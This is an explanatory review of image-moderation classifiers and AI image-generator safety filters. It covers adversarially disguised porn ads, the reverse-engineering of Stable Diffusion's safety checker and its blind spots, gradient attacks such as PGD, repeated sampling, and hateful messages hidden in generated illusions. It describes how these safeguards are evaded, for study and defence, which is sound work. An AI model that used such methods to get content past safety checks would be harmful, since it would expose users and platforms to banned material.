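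The collection also contains only advertisements that Malèna found, so it leaves out those whose text Malèna missed and those disguised so thoroughly that no explicit region remained clear. Some of these may have been even harder for the four detectors to catch. A fairer comparison would have run Malèna and the four detectors on the 250 labelled advertisements, but the paper gives only Malèna's results for that set.

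### No sign of computed perturbations

The researchers searched the collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered but got past all four detectors, as pictures with a successful computed perturbation might. They found none, even when they included pictures without contact details.

To check whether Malèna could detect such pictures, the researchers made 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model using the method of Carlini and Wagner, a standard attack that searches for very small changes. Yahoo's model rated all 200 as not explicit, while Malèna caught 196. Malèna would therefore probably have noticed if spammers had been posting many such pictures, but it could have missed perturbations computed against Malèna itself or a similar detector.

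A more serious problem is that the researchers looked for pictures that had fooled all four detectors. A spammer on Tieba had no reason to fool Google or Clarifai. Perturbations often transfer poorly between detectors, so the collection could have included pictures that fooled one detector but failed the researchers' test. Given the search results, widespread use of perturbations that fool many detectors is unlikely, but the search is much weaker evidence about perturbations aimed at one service.

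Spammers also had little reason to compute adversarial perturbations. Ordinary noise and stickers already got most of the collected advertisements past any given detector, and image-editing software can easily produce hundreds of variants, so losing many of them mattered little. One Tieba advertisement appeared 4,171 times, posted from 251 accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but an advertisement only has to stay up long enough for some people to see it.

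Later evidence from phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that a security company's detector had classified with low confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They acknowledge that neither search could settle whether attackers use such examples. The low-confidence samples would not include a page perturbed so that the detector classified it as safe with high confidence, and a successful attack may never reach a public database.

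In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) found some possible exceptions. They reviewed 1,000 phishing pages missed by each of four detectors that recognise company logos. Visible differences, such as a missing, recoloured or outdated logo, accounted for 35 to 76 percent of the misses, depending on the detector. In the rest, the logo looked much like the real one, and many of those the researchers analysed scored just below the threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have adjusted the logos deliberately, but an old or badly copied logo could also score just below the threshold, so the attackers' intent can't be determined from the scores alone.

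### Using the contact details against the advertisers

Yuan and colleagues recommend that platforms also target the contact details, because an advertisement is useless without them. Spammers had already begun to disguise these details. A widely used open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the collection, and more than 200 advertisements replaced words such as messaging app names with slang, emoji or similar-sounding characters. But the spammers had to reuse their contacts. A single QR code for a pornographic app appeared in 669 different advertisements, so a platform that could read it once could block all of them, however the spammers had altered the pictures.

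Malèna was too slow to check uploads as users posted them. It took 2.3 seconds per picture on a computer with one graphics card, although the researchers expected more hardware to solve this. It would also miss disguised pornography that advertised nothing, because it discarded pictures without text or a QR code.

### How far the findings apply elsewhere

Both platforms were Chinese, and the researchers think China's strict ban on pornography gave spammers an unusually strong reason to disguise their pictures. They also checked 80,000 pictures from popular Twitter posts and found only six disguised advertisements. That is about one in 13,000, a fourteenth of the rate in the Chinese collection. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain, but even twice as many would have been only about a seventh of the Chinese rate.

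In *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found 12.4 million Twitter posts promoting illicit goods and services over about six months in 2022 and 2023. About 70 percent of them advertised pornography or sexual services. The researchers identified posts by their text and did not count disguised pictures, so their total can't be compared with the six found in 2018. They also found advertisers using jargon, or writing a harmless post and putting the real message in the username or an attached picture.

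The detection rates are also for 2018 models. Later, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) provided a public benchmark of disguised images, and *Old Tricks, New Models* tested simple edits on OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's moderation services.

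## The safety filter shipped with Stable Diffusion in 2022

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, twelve days after announcing a version for researchers. Anyone could download the program with its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and run it on their own computer. The developers had added a safety checker three days before the release, without documenting how it worked or what it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out both from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

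### How the checker judged a picture

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for pictures and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the checker's version) that represents the input's content. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, training moved the embeddings of matching pictures and texts closer together. The embedding of the word "dog" should therefore be closer to a dog photograph's embedding than to a car photograph's.

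This allowed the developers to build a checker out of words, with no need to train a new classifier on labelled pictures. They chose 17 words and phrases for content they wanted to block and stored the embedding of each. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, the checker computes the picture's embedding $a$ and compares it with each stored embedding $b$ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

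$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The checker multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and the checker blacks out a picture if its score for any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

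The arithmetic is the same with three numbers as with 768. Suppose a picture's embedding is (2, 1, 2), a concept's embedding is (3, −6, 2) and the concept's threshold is 0.195, all invented values. The similarity is

$$\frac{2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-6) + 2 \times 2}{3 \times 7} = \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.190$$

This is just below the threshold, so the picture passes unless it is too similar to one of the other 16 concepts.

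Three further "special care" concepts describe young children. A match with one lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01 but does not block a picture by itself. In the example, the threshold would drop to 0.185 and the checker would block the picture. The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' paper mistakenly reverses this step, applying stricter thresholds to pictures that match no special concept. In the code published by Hugging Face (2023), the company whose software library included the checker, a match makes the checker stricter.

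The real thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.22. Even a picture and a fitting caption rarely have a CLIP similarity above about 0.4, so a change of 0.01 matters more than it seems to. The developers set these values by hand. Boykis (2022), an engineer who explained the code in a blog post, called content safety "a very human-judgment driven task" despite the sophistication of the models. According to a comment in the code, making the checker stricter may also block more harmless pictures. Customers of commercial moderation services faced the same trade-off, but they knew they had to choose a threshold.

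### What was on the list

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Although a word can't be read directly from its embedding, anyone can guess a word, run it through CLIP and see whether the result matches. Rando and colleagues tried the 10,000 most common English words along with lists of swear words, body parts and popular forum names. This took about a minute on a graphics card that could be rented for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special ones exactly, and made close guesses at the rest.

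After releasing the paper, the researchers learned that LAION, which had compiled Stable Diffusion's training pictures, had the list in a public repository that nothing linked to. The list confirmed their results, although it contained five special concepts and the checker used only three. The researchers could not explain the difference.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and none covered violence or gore. In the researchers' trials, the checker did not block violent pictures, even of children. The special concepts made no difference because they only lower the thresholds for sexual content. The commercial services tested in 2019 had also been weak on violence, but several had a category for it. Stable Diffusion's gap came from the choice of words and is weak evidence of what CLIP can recognise. Adding phrases for violent content would probably have caught some of it and caused more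 false alarms.

Rando and colleagues also found that some prompts led to sexual images that passed the checker, in one case about half the time.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. The researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of the 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), perhaps because of the captions it learned from. Fifteen pictures are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is hard to attribute to chance. The checker also matched some abstract images to sexual concepts.

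Whether such errors matter depends on the use. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) calls the checker unsuitable for experiments on removing inappropriate content, because its false-positive rate is high, but suitable for warning users. An artist who loses a harmless picture can generate another, but a company that relies on the checker to keep violent pictures away from children has no protection, and could not have learned this from the documentation in 2022.

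### Who controls the pixels

Every attack on the commercial services altered a finished picture before the service judged it.

Someone using a hosted generator, which runs on the provider's computers, never has that opportunity. The user submits a prompt, sometimes with a picture to edit, and the provider checks the result before returning it. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that attackers who cannot change a generator can still craft its inputs. They can also resubmit the same prompt, which normally gives a different picture each time because a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

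A person who has downloaded the weights controls the whole program and can run it without the checker.

| | Uploader to a moderated platform | User of a hosted generator | User of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | The finished picture | The prompt, and sometimes an input picture | The whole program |
| Can alter pixels before the check | Yes | Only in an input picture | Yes |
| Learns from each attempt | Whether the picture passes, and sometimes a score | Usually only whether a picture appears | Everything the checker computes |
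| After a failure | Edits the picture again | Changes the prompt or requests a new sample | Can remove the checker |

Some cases share features of both columns. A website might run Stable Diffusion on its own server with the public checker switched on. Its users cannot alter the pixels, but they can study an exact copy of the checker on their own computers, where the website can't count their queries or hide the scores. A platform that used the same checker on uploads would be even more vulnerable, because an uploader could calculate a perturbation directly from the checker's weights. None of the commercial services had made their models' weights available.

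### Which earlier findings carry over

The threshold problem affects every checker that turns a score into a decision. An uploader can lower an image's score by editing it, and the user of a hosted generator can get a new score by generating another image. For example, the same swimsuit prompt produced eight pictures that were blocked and seven that passed.

Repeated sampling makes a low error rate less reassuring. Suppose a checker misses 5 percent of the banned pictures that a generator produces (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such pictures passes is

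$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64 percent. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so their errors are probably correlated and the real chance is somewhat lower. Even so, a miss rate measured on single pictures understates how often a persistent user will succeed. The provider's advantage is that it can count how many times it has blocked each account.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter checked only for sexual content, so a violent image could pass without being an adversarial example. Amazon's moderation service had the same limit when it launched in 2017, although Amazon told its customers what the service covered.

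An attacker can learn less from repeated queries to a hosted generator than from repeated queries to an image moderation service. The attacker can find out which prompts produce a picture, but cannot use the gradient estimates that worked on Clarifai, because those require sending slightly altered copies of a picture to the output check. A provider that wants to detect these attempts would therefore have to search for runs of similar prompts or blocked results instead of similar uploads.

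The tests of simple edits, blending, computed perturbations and transfer apply only where users supply images, which several generators now accept. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the prompt, any input picture, the two together and the finished picture. The earlier findings are relevant to the check on the input picture, but an attacker must also get past the other checks. The generator produces a new picture, which may not preserve small changes to the original, and the output check judges that new picture.

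Those findings become relevant again when someone wants to post a generated picture on a moderated platform, because they can edit it first, just as any other uploader can.

Other parts of the earlier work are no use at the output check. A noise filter between the generator and the checker would have no attacker's noise to remove. PSNR and SSIM compare a picture with its original, and a picture generated from a prompt alone has no original. Researchers also cannot measure bypasses by altering flagged pictures, so they have to generate many pictures, have people decide which ones break the rules, and count how many of those the checker passed.

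Even a perfect safety checker on an open-weight model would stop only people who leave it switched on. Rando and colleagues therefore argue that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Black Forest Labs (2026), the developer of the open-weight FLUX.2 generators, took a related approach, training its models further to resist misuse. It reports that this reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent before release. It also says that standard moderation by whoever runs the models can remove most or all of the remaining vulnerabilities for sexual images of people who did not consent and for child sexual abuse material. Someone running the model at home can leave out that moderation. NVIDIA's page for one such open-weight generator tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves.

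### Documenting the filter

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the 17 concepts. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. But according to the description that natolambert added to Stable Diffusion's page in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, they hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely. A content warning would have been enough to protect users from the words, and reverse-engineering the concepts took only a minute of computing. Because of the secrecy, one user assumed that the checker covered more than it did, and asked in the discussion of natolambert's text for at least a broad hint of what it detected "besides nudity".

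CompVis, the research group that published the checker, later added a model card, which is a short document describing a model's intended use, performance and limitations. The card lists CLIP as the parent model but gives no concepts or thresholds. Its sections on training data, testing data and results contain only the words "More information needed".

Rando and colleagues wanted developers to publish how their safety measures work, along with an updated list of known failures, as is common in software security. Such a list gives attackers little extra help when a model's weights are open, because they can remove the checker anyway. Secrecy then does the most harm to developers building on the model, who might have added a violence filter if they had known they needed one. Publishing failures is riskier for a hosted generator, because outsiders cannot inspect its checks and the list would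 show them what to try. Publishing results by category is a reasonable compromise, since it reveals weak areas without revealing which prompts succeed.

OpenAI now publishes such results. Its 2025 *Sora 2 System Card* described checks on prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. The 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for nine categories of prompts designed to produce banned pictures. The table shows three of these categories for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models.

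| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Sexual and violent prompts seem to have similar results in the last column, but most of the violent prompts produced a safe picture, which left the checks much less to stop. When the safe pictures are left out, an unsafe one got through in 0.6 percent of the remaining sexual cases, 3.8 percent of the violent ones and 22 percent of those involving wrongdoing. The checks may therefore still handle sexual content best, as they did in 2022, though the gap is uncertain. Judging by the percentages, the wrongdoing figure is based on only seven unsafe pictures. The blocked cases may also include requests that OpenAI refused before generating anything, so these are not error rates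 for the output check alone. The card also doesn't report how often the system blocks harmless requests, which was the other problem with Stable Diffusion's checker.

Documentation of open-weight generators is uneven. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Rando and colleagues did so with Stable Diffusion's filter, but could not have done the same with OpenAI's DALL·E because its filter was secret. They still had to guess the words on Stable Diffusion's list, so open code did not make up for missing documentation. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the model card for FLUX.2, released in November 2025, covers risks and licensing, but the Index found no list of data sources and no training code.

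Pressure for fuller disclosure has recently come from child-safety work, where platforms use classifiers to find abuse images that hash matching cannot recognise. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) called for developers to document these classifiers. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises the paper's position as treating transparency as a baseline rather than a burden. In November, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for such images with a model card covering its data, evaluation and known limitations.

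Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the card showed the main signal detecting about 61 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. Such figures help platforms set thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers of child-safety classifiers publish no such cards, partly for fear of criticism or legal liability, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better or worse.

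## Classifiers trained on photographs judging generated images

A safety checker may misjudge a generated picture as it leaves the generator, or judge it correctly but misjudge an altered copy. Tests of commercial services before 2022 mostly measured the effect of alterations. Mistakes on unaltered pictures appear only as side results, such as Microsoft's failure to clearly flag 46 of Li and colleagues' 100 pornographic pictures. None of these tests used pictures from text-to-image generators. Yet mistakes on unaltered pictures matter most for a hosted generator, because its users can't edit a picture before the output check.

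A classifier learns which visual patterns go with each label in its training pictures, and it may make mistakes on pictures from other sources if those patterns are missing. A difference between the training pictures and the pictures a model has to judge is called distribution shift. For instance, a nudity detector trained on photographs may rely on skin texture, which an oil painting lacks.

### Eight classifiers and 10,146 pictures

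In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on real-world and generated images. They turned the 11 kinds of content banned by OpenAI's DALL·E policy into 158 search phrases, then used these to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each result, and a third settled disagreements. After dropping 2,786 unclassifiable pictures, they had 5,060 web images (1,832 unsafe) and 5,086 generated ones (2,216 unsafe).

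The labels are uncertain. The annotators' agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even a very good classifier would often contradict the labels. The policy also banned content that most moderation services don't look for, namely political posters, pictures of medical treatment and spam.

Four of the five conventional classifiers use the CLIP network. They are Stable Diffusion's own safety checker; Q16, trained on photographs with moral ratings; NSFW_Detector, trained on web images; and MultiHeaded, trained on 800 generated images. The fifth, NudeNet, is a smaller network that its developer trained from scratch on about 160,000 pictures. The other three classifiers are built on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which are vision-language models that answer written questions about a picture. The researchers asked each model the same question in three wordings and took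 the majority answer.

### Scores by category

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags, $FP$ the number of harmless pictures it flags, and $FN$ the number of unsafe pictures it misses. For each category, the table gives the average score of all the classifiers that cover it. The last column gives the score a classifier would get by flagging every picture, which is calculated from the published counts.

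| Category | Unsafe share of pictures | Average F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 52% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sexual | 65% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Hate | 16% | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect sexual and shocking content well but need to improve on hate, harassment and self-harm. They may be right, but F1 scores are weak evidence because they depend heavily on the share of pictures that are unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.785 on sexual content, almost exactly what it would have scored by blocking everything. The checker presumably let many harmless pictures through, which makes it more useful than blocking everything, but its F1 score barely reflects that difference.

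The low scores for hate understate how well the models did, because harmless pictures outnumbered hateful ones five to one. GPT-4V missed only 14 percent of the hateful pictures but wrongly flagged 43 percent of the harmless ones, which gave it a score of 0.42. With the same error rates on an evenly split collection, it would have scored 0.75. Q16 missed 31 percent of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the harmless ones. Both results are poor, but a platform that sends flagged pictures to reviewers might prefer GPT-4V's mistakes, while one that deletes them automatically might prefer Q16's. Some of the misses were blatant, including swastika tattoos that neither model flagged.

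### Web images against generated ones

The sexual category gives the clearest comparison between the two sources, because seven of the eight classifiers cover it.

| Classifier | F1 on web images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
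| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Part of each drop comes from the mix of images, since 69 percent of the web images in this category were unsafe but only 61 percent of the generated ones. The effect is probably small. A classifier that caught 80 percent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 30 percent of harmless ones in both groups would score 0.83 on the web images and 0.80 on the generated ones, a much smaller drop than Stable Diffusion's checker had. In the violence category, the unsafe share was larger among the generated images, yet Q16 still fell from 0.69 to 0.61 and GPT-4V from 0.77 to 0.71.

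Generated images were not harder for every classifier. MultiHeaded, the only conventional classifier trained on generated images, did better on them, as distribution shift would predict. NSFW_Detector was trained on images from an earlier LAION collection, so the web images in this test may have suited it unusually well. LLaVA's large gain has no such obvious explanation.

Qu and colleagues sorted the misjudged images by content. Many of the unsafe generated images that classifiers had missed showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style. Others were grids of small pictures, usually four or nine. To test both features, the researchers took web images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had judged correctly, used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made grids of 4, 9 and 16 small pictures. After they removed cases in which repainting had changed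 the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell with stronger styles and finer grids.

This supports their explanation, but there were only 17 originals, and the classifiers had judged all of them correctly to begin with, so accuracy could only fall. The grid effect may be mostly due to the small size of each picture. A classifier that shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels has only 56 by 56 pixels for each picture in a grid of 16. A generator could avoid the problem by checking each picture before combining them, but a platform that receives the finished grid can't.

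It is also debatable whether a classifier should flag a painted nude, since Google's adult classifier allows artistic nudity by design. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open but count such pictures as unsafe because the DALL·E policy makes no exception for style.

### Alterations too small to notice

The researchers ran the robustness tests only on pictures that a classifier had judged correctly, so these results measure a different failure than the F1 scores do. They drew 500 such pictures at random, three times for each classifier and source, and allowed no colour value to change by more than 1% of the full scale. This limit kept the PSNR at 40 decibels or higher, so the altered pictures were far cleaner than those that had fooled Clarifai and Google.

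They added either Gaussian noise or one of three computed perturbations. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes every colour value once, by the full allowance, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes up to 100 smaller steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error on picture $x_t$ with correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls any value that has moved too far back within the allowance. Recalculating the gradient after each step makes the attack much stronger. DeepFool also works in steps, but looks for the shortest route to the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". All three need the model's weights, so the researchers could not run them on GPT-4V.

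The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier still judged correctly, in the order web / generated.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 50 / 31 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 12 |
| MultiHeaded | 71 / 47 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 16 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 60 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 |
| NSFW_Detector | 60 / 45 | 0 / 0 | 42 / 33 |
| NudeNet | 11 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 8 |
| LLaVA | 78 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 46 / 47 |
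| InstructBLIP | 62 / 65 | 47 / 57 | 16 / 32 |

Gaussian noise had almost no effect. Every conventional classifier kept at least 99.9 percent of its correct answers, and LLaVA, the worst affected, kept about 95 percent. The earlier tests in which noise defeated commercial services used far heavier noise. PGD, under the same limit as the Gaussian noise, defeated all five conventional classifiers on practically every picture, which shows how much more effective computed changes are than random ones.

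NudeNet did worst on average, with 30 percent on web images and 29 percent on generated ones. Without the Gaussian noise, its averages fall to 7 and 5 percent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to its training from scratch. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images before anyone adapted it for safety, and such varied training may produce features that small changes disturb less. This is plausible, but NudeNet also has a different network design, and one example isn't enough to separate the two causes. Any protection CLIP gave the other four classifiers disappeared under PGD.

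Under FGSM, the conventional classifiers were 3 to 25 percentage points less accurate on generated images than on web images, with the largest gap for Stable Diffusion's checker. The researchers report a maximum difference of 10 points, but they average over all four alterations. Two of those can show almost no gap, because the classifiers still judge nearly every picture correctly under Gaussian noise and none correctly under PGD. The researchers found that classifiers were usually less confident about generated images, even when they judged them correctly. A less confident judgement is closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation can reverse it. The same perturbation also tended to increase the error more on generated images. InstructBLIP was the exception and was more robust on generated images.

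The vision-language models look much more robust, possibly only because the attacks on them were weaker. An attack on a conventional classifier has to lower one score, but these models produce text that a second program interprets, so the attacks had to push them towards particular wording. For LLaVA, 100 steps of PGD worked only slightly better than a single step of FGSM, which suggests that the search was getting stuck. LLaVA also processes images with CLIP, which had not protected the conventional classifiers against PGD.

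### Retraining on both kinds of picture

Qu and colleagues turned LLaVA into a classifier, PerspectiveVision, by training it on 80 percent of their labelled pictures with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Customers can choose which of the 11 categories to block. To teach the model to respect that choice, the researchers varied the categories listed with each training picture and labelled an unsafe picture "safe" whenever its category was missing from the list.

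On the remaining 20 percent of the pictures, PerspectiveVision scored 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. A simpler classifier that the researchers trained on CLIP's output did slightly better, at 0.859, but much worse on pictures from other collections.

The researchers also tested PerspectiveVision on five outside collections and report an average score of 0.836, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the five scores in their table average 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V. Three of the collections appear to contain only unsafe pictures, so a classifier that flagged everything would score perfectly on them. The other two are mixed and therefore more informative. PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 on photographs with moral ratings and 0.675 on MultiHeaded's generated images, while GPT-4V scored 0.532 and 0.577. Training on generated pictures probably helped with other generated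 pictures, but most of the gain on the researchers' own collection did not carry over.

*T2ISafety* (2025) found that safety classifiers did best on their own developers' collections and lost more than 0.2 in F1 on others. MultiHeaded scored 0.94 on its developers' generated images but 0.50 on UnsafeBench. The scores *T2ISafety* lists for PerspectiveVision on the two mixed collections, 0.623 and 0.500, are identical to those Qu and colleagues published for a CLIP-based alternative. They probably describe that version, so they may not be an independent test.

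PerspectiveVision resisted alterations better than the original LLaVA. Averaged over the same four alterations, it kept 95 percent of its correct answers on UnsafeBench pictures and 91 percent on MultiHeaded pictures. Its training included no adversarial examples, so the improvement may have come from its predictions having become more confident on this task. The doubts about how well the attacks worked on LLaVA apply here too.

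### Agreement with people on newer generators

Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The images came from a study of seven generators, most of them newer multimodal language models that also produce images. The two annotators agreed with each other much more than UnsafeBench's annotators had, scoring 0.786 on a similar scale. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human labels on 59.0 percent of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5 percent and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2 percent.

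With 400 pictures, sampling error is only about 5 percentage points for the lowest figure and 3 for the highest, so the ranking is secure, but the reasons for it are less clear. The study covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones, while Stable Diffusion's checker looks only for sexual content. Many of its disagreements may therefore come from its word list rather than from distribution shift. Agreement rates also don't show whether a checker missed unsafe pictures or flagged safe ones. If 59 percent of the pictures were safe, a checker that passed everything would have done equally well.

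Classifiers also disagree with one another more often about generated images. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 1.5 million web photographs passed all four classifiers tested, including Stable Diffusion's checker, but only 84 percent of 7.9 million generated images did. One of the four, Llama Guard 3, caused most of the difference. The two collections weren't matched for content, so the generated one may simply have contained more borderline pictures.

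Some newer failures have more to do with what counts as harmful than with how a picture looks. ShieldGemma 2, Google's open-weight image classifier, passed 55.5 percent of the pictures that participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of harms in the Global South, had identified as harmful. It checked for only three kinds of content. For *FVH-Bench* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues used current generators to make pictures that look innocent but serve a harmful purpose, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Five dedicated safety classifiers caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of 500 such pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6 percent with a general safety policy and 90.8 percent when it checked separately for each way a picture could do harm. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures of the same types. The second method may be partly fitted to the test, because Zhu and colleagues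 based it on the same five harmful functions they used to write the prompts.

### Hate messages hidden in generated scenes

Image generators can also produce optical illusions, in which the light and dark parts of an ordinary scene form a word or symbol that stands out from a distance. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 hateful words and symbols with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 pictures. Three annotators found the message in 1,571 of them. It was obvious at once in 1,031 and became visible only after blurring or shrinking in the other 540.

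These pictures share features with both ordinary misclassifications and adversarial examples. Nobody altered them after generation or optimized them against a classifier, so a checker that passes one has misclassified an unaltered picture. But as with an adversarial example, someone arranged the picture to hide its message, and viewers can still find it.

Four moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each flagged between 0 and 2 percent of the illusions. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 3 to 4 percent. Q16 flagged the most, at 21 percent of the hidden words and 25 percent of the symbols. The paper doesn't report how often Q16 flagged the same scenes without a hateful message, so it may have been reacting to the scenery in some cases.

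The commercial services had flagged only 0 to 44 percent of the same words and symbols when they were shown plainly, so the illusions were not the main obstacle. OpenAI's service had no hate category for images, so the researchers used its overall verdict. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists harassment, a related category, as applying to text only. Google's SafeSearch has no hate category either. These services' low scores are therefore partly due to what their providers chose to cover.

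The results from vision-language models are much better evidence that hiding the message works. GPT-4o recognised all 62 messages as hateful when they were shown plainly, but flagged only 2 to 3 percent of the illusions. The best of the nine models flagged about 10 percent. Every model also missed most harmless messages, identifying fewer than 10 percent of the single digits that the researchers hid in 260 pictures.

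The researchers trace the problem to the part of each model that processes the picture, often a version of CLIP. CLIP's embeddings grouped the illusions by scene, regardless of the hidden message. CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe the most obvious content of a picture, so its training did little to make it represent a large pattern running across many objects. Qu and colleagues found that blurring each picture and then increasing its contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3 to 70 percent and Q16's from 21 to 82 percent. The blur removes the details of the scene but leaves the larger shape. Blurring had similarly recovered greys from Li and colleagues' black-and-white pictures. Shrinking the picture has a similar effect, according to *SemVink* (2025). At full size, the models in that study recognized at most about 5 percent of hidden text and objects.

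Newer models still had trouble reading characters hidden in pictures. *SMSP* (2026) tested six models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and their accuracy was more than 65 percent lower on hidden characters than on plain ones. People read almost all of the hidden characters.

Purpose-built detectors do far better. Qu and colleagues gathered about 3,000 illusions, half of them harmless, and retrained CLIP on 80 percent of the set. It correctly classified 94 percent of the remaining pictures. The detector in *Now You See the Hate* (2026) found 99 percent of hidden hate speech and 96 percent of hidden symbols in pictures it had not trained on. Both results come from the same collection of 62 messages, so they are weaker evidence about slogans or symbols absent from a detector's training data.

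## Simple edits retried on newer moderation models

Providers have updated or replaced the classifiers that researchers fooled between 2016 and 2019. OpenAI, for example, says its current moderation service is built on GPT-4o, which handles both text and images. Newer models are trained on many more images, including many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed, which could help them handle simple edits. Tests from 2023 and 2026 suggest that they make fewer of some mistakes but that simple edits can still fool them.

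### Disguises copied from real uploads

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, by Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, centres on a public collection of disguised pictures. Several of the researchers worked on advertising safety at Google, and the disguises resemble ones they had seen people use against Google's image filters. The 22 disguises include colour changes, distortions of shape, blends with a second picture, overlaid icons or patterns, and neural-network effects such as repainting a photograph in another style. The spammers on Chinese social media had used some of the same tricks in 2018.

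The disguised pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the benchmark measures whether a classifier still recognises a dog or a bird. This is only indirect evidence about detecting pornography or violence. Strong disguises make it hard even for people to tell dog breeds apart, so the researchers scored answers in 16 broad categories. They weighted the categories equally because a classifier that recognised only dogs would otherwise have scored almost 53 percent.

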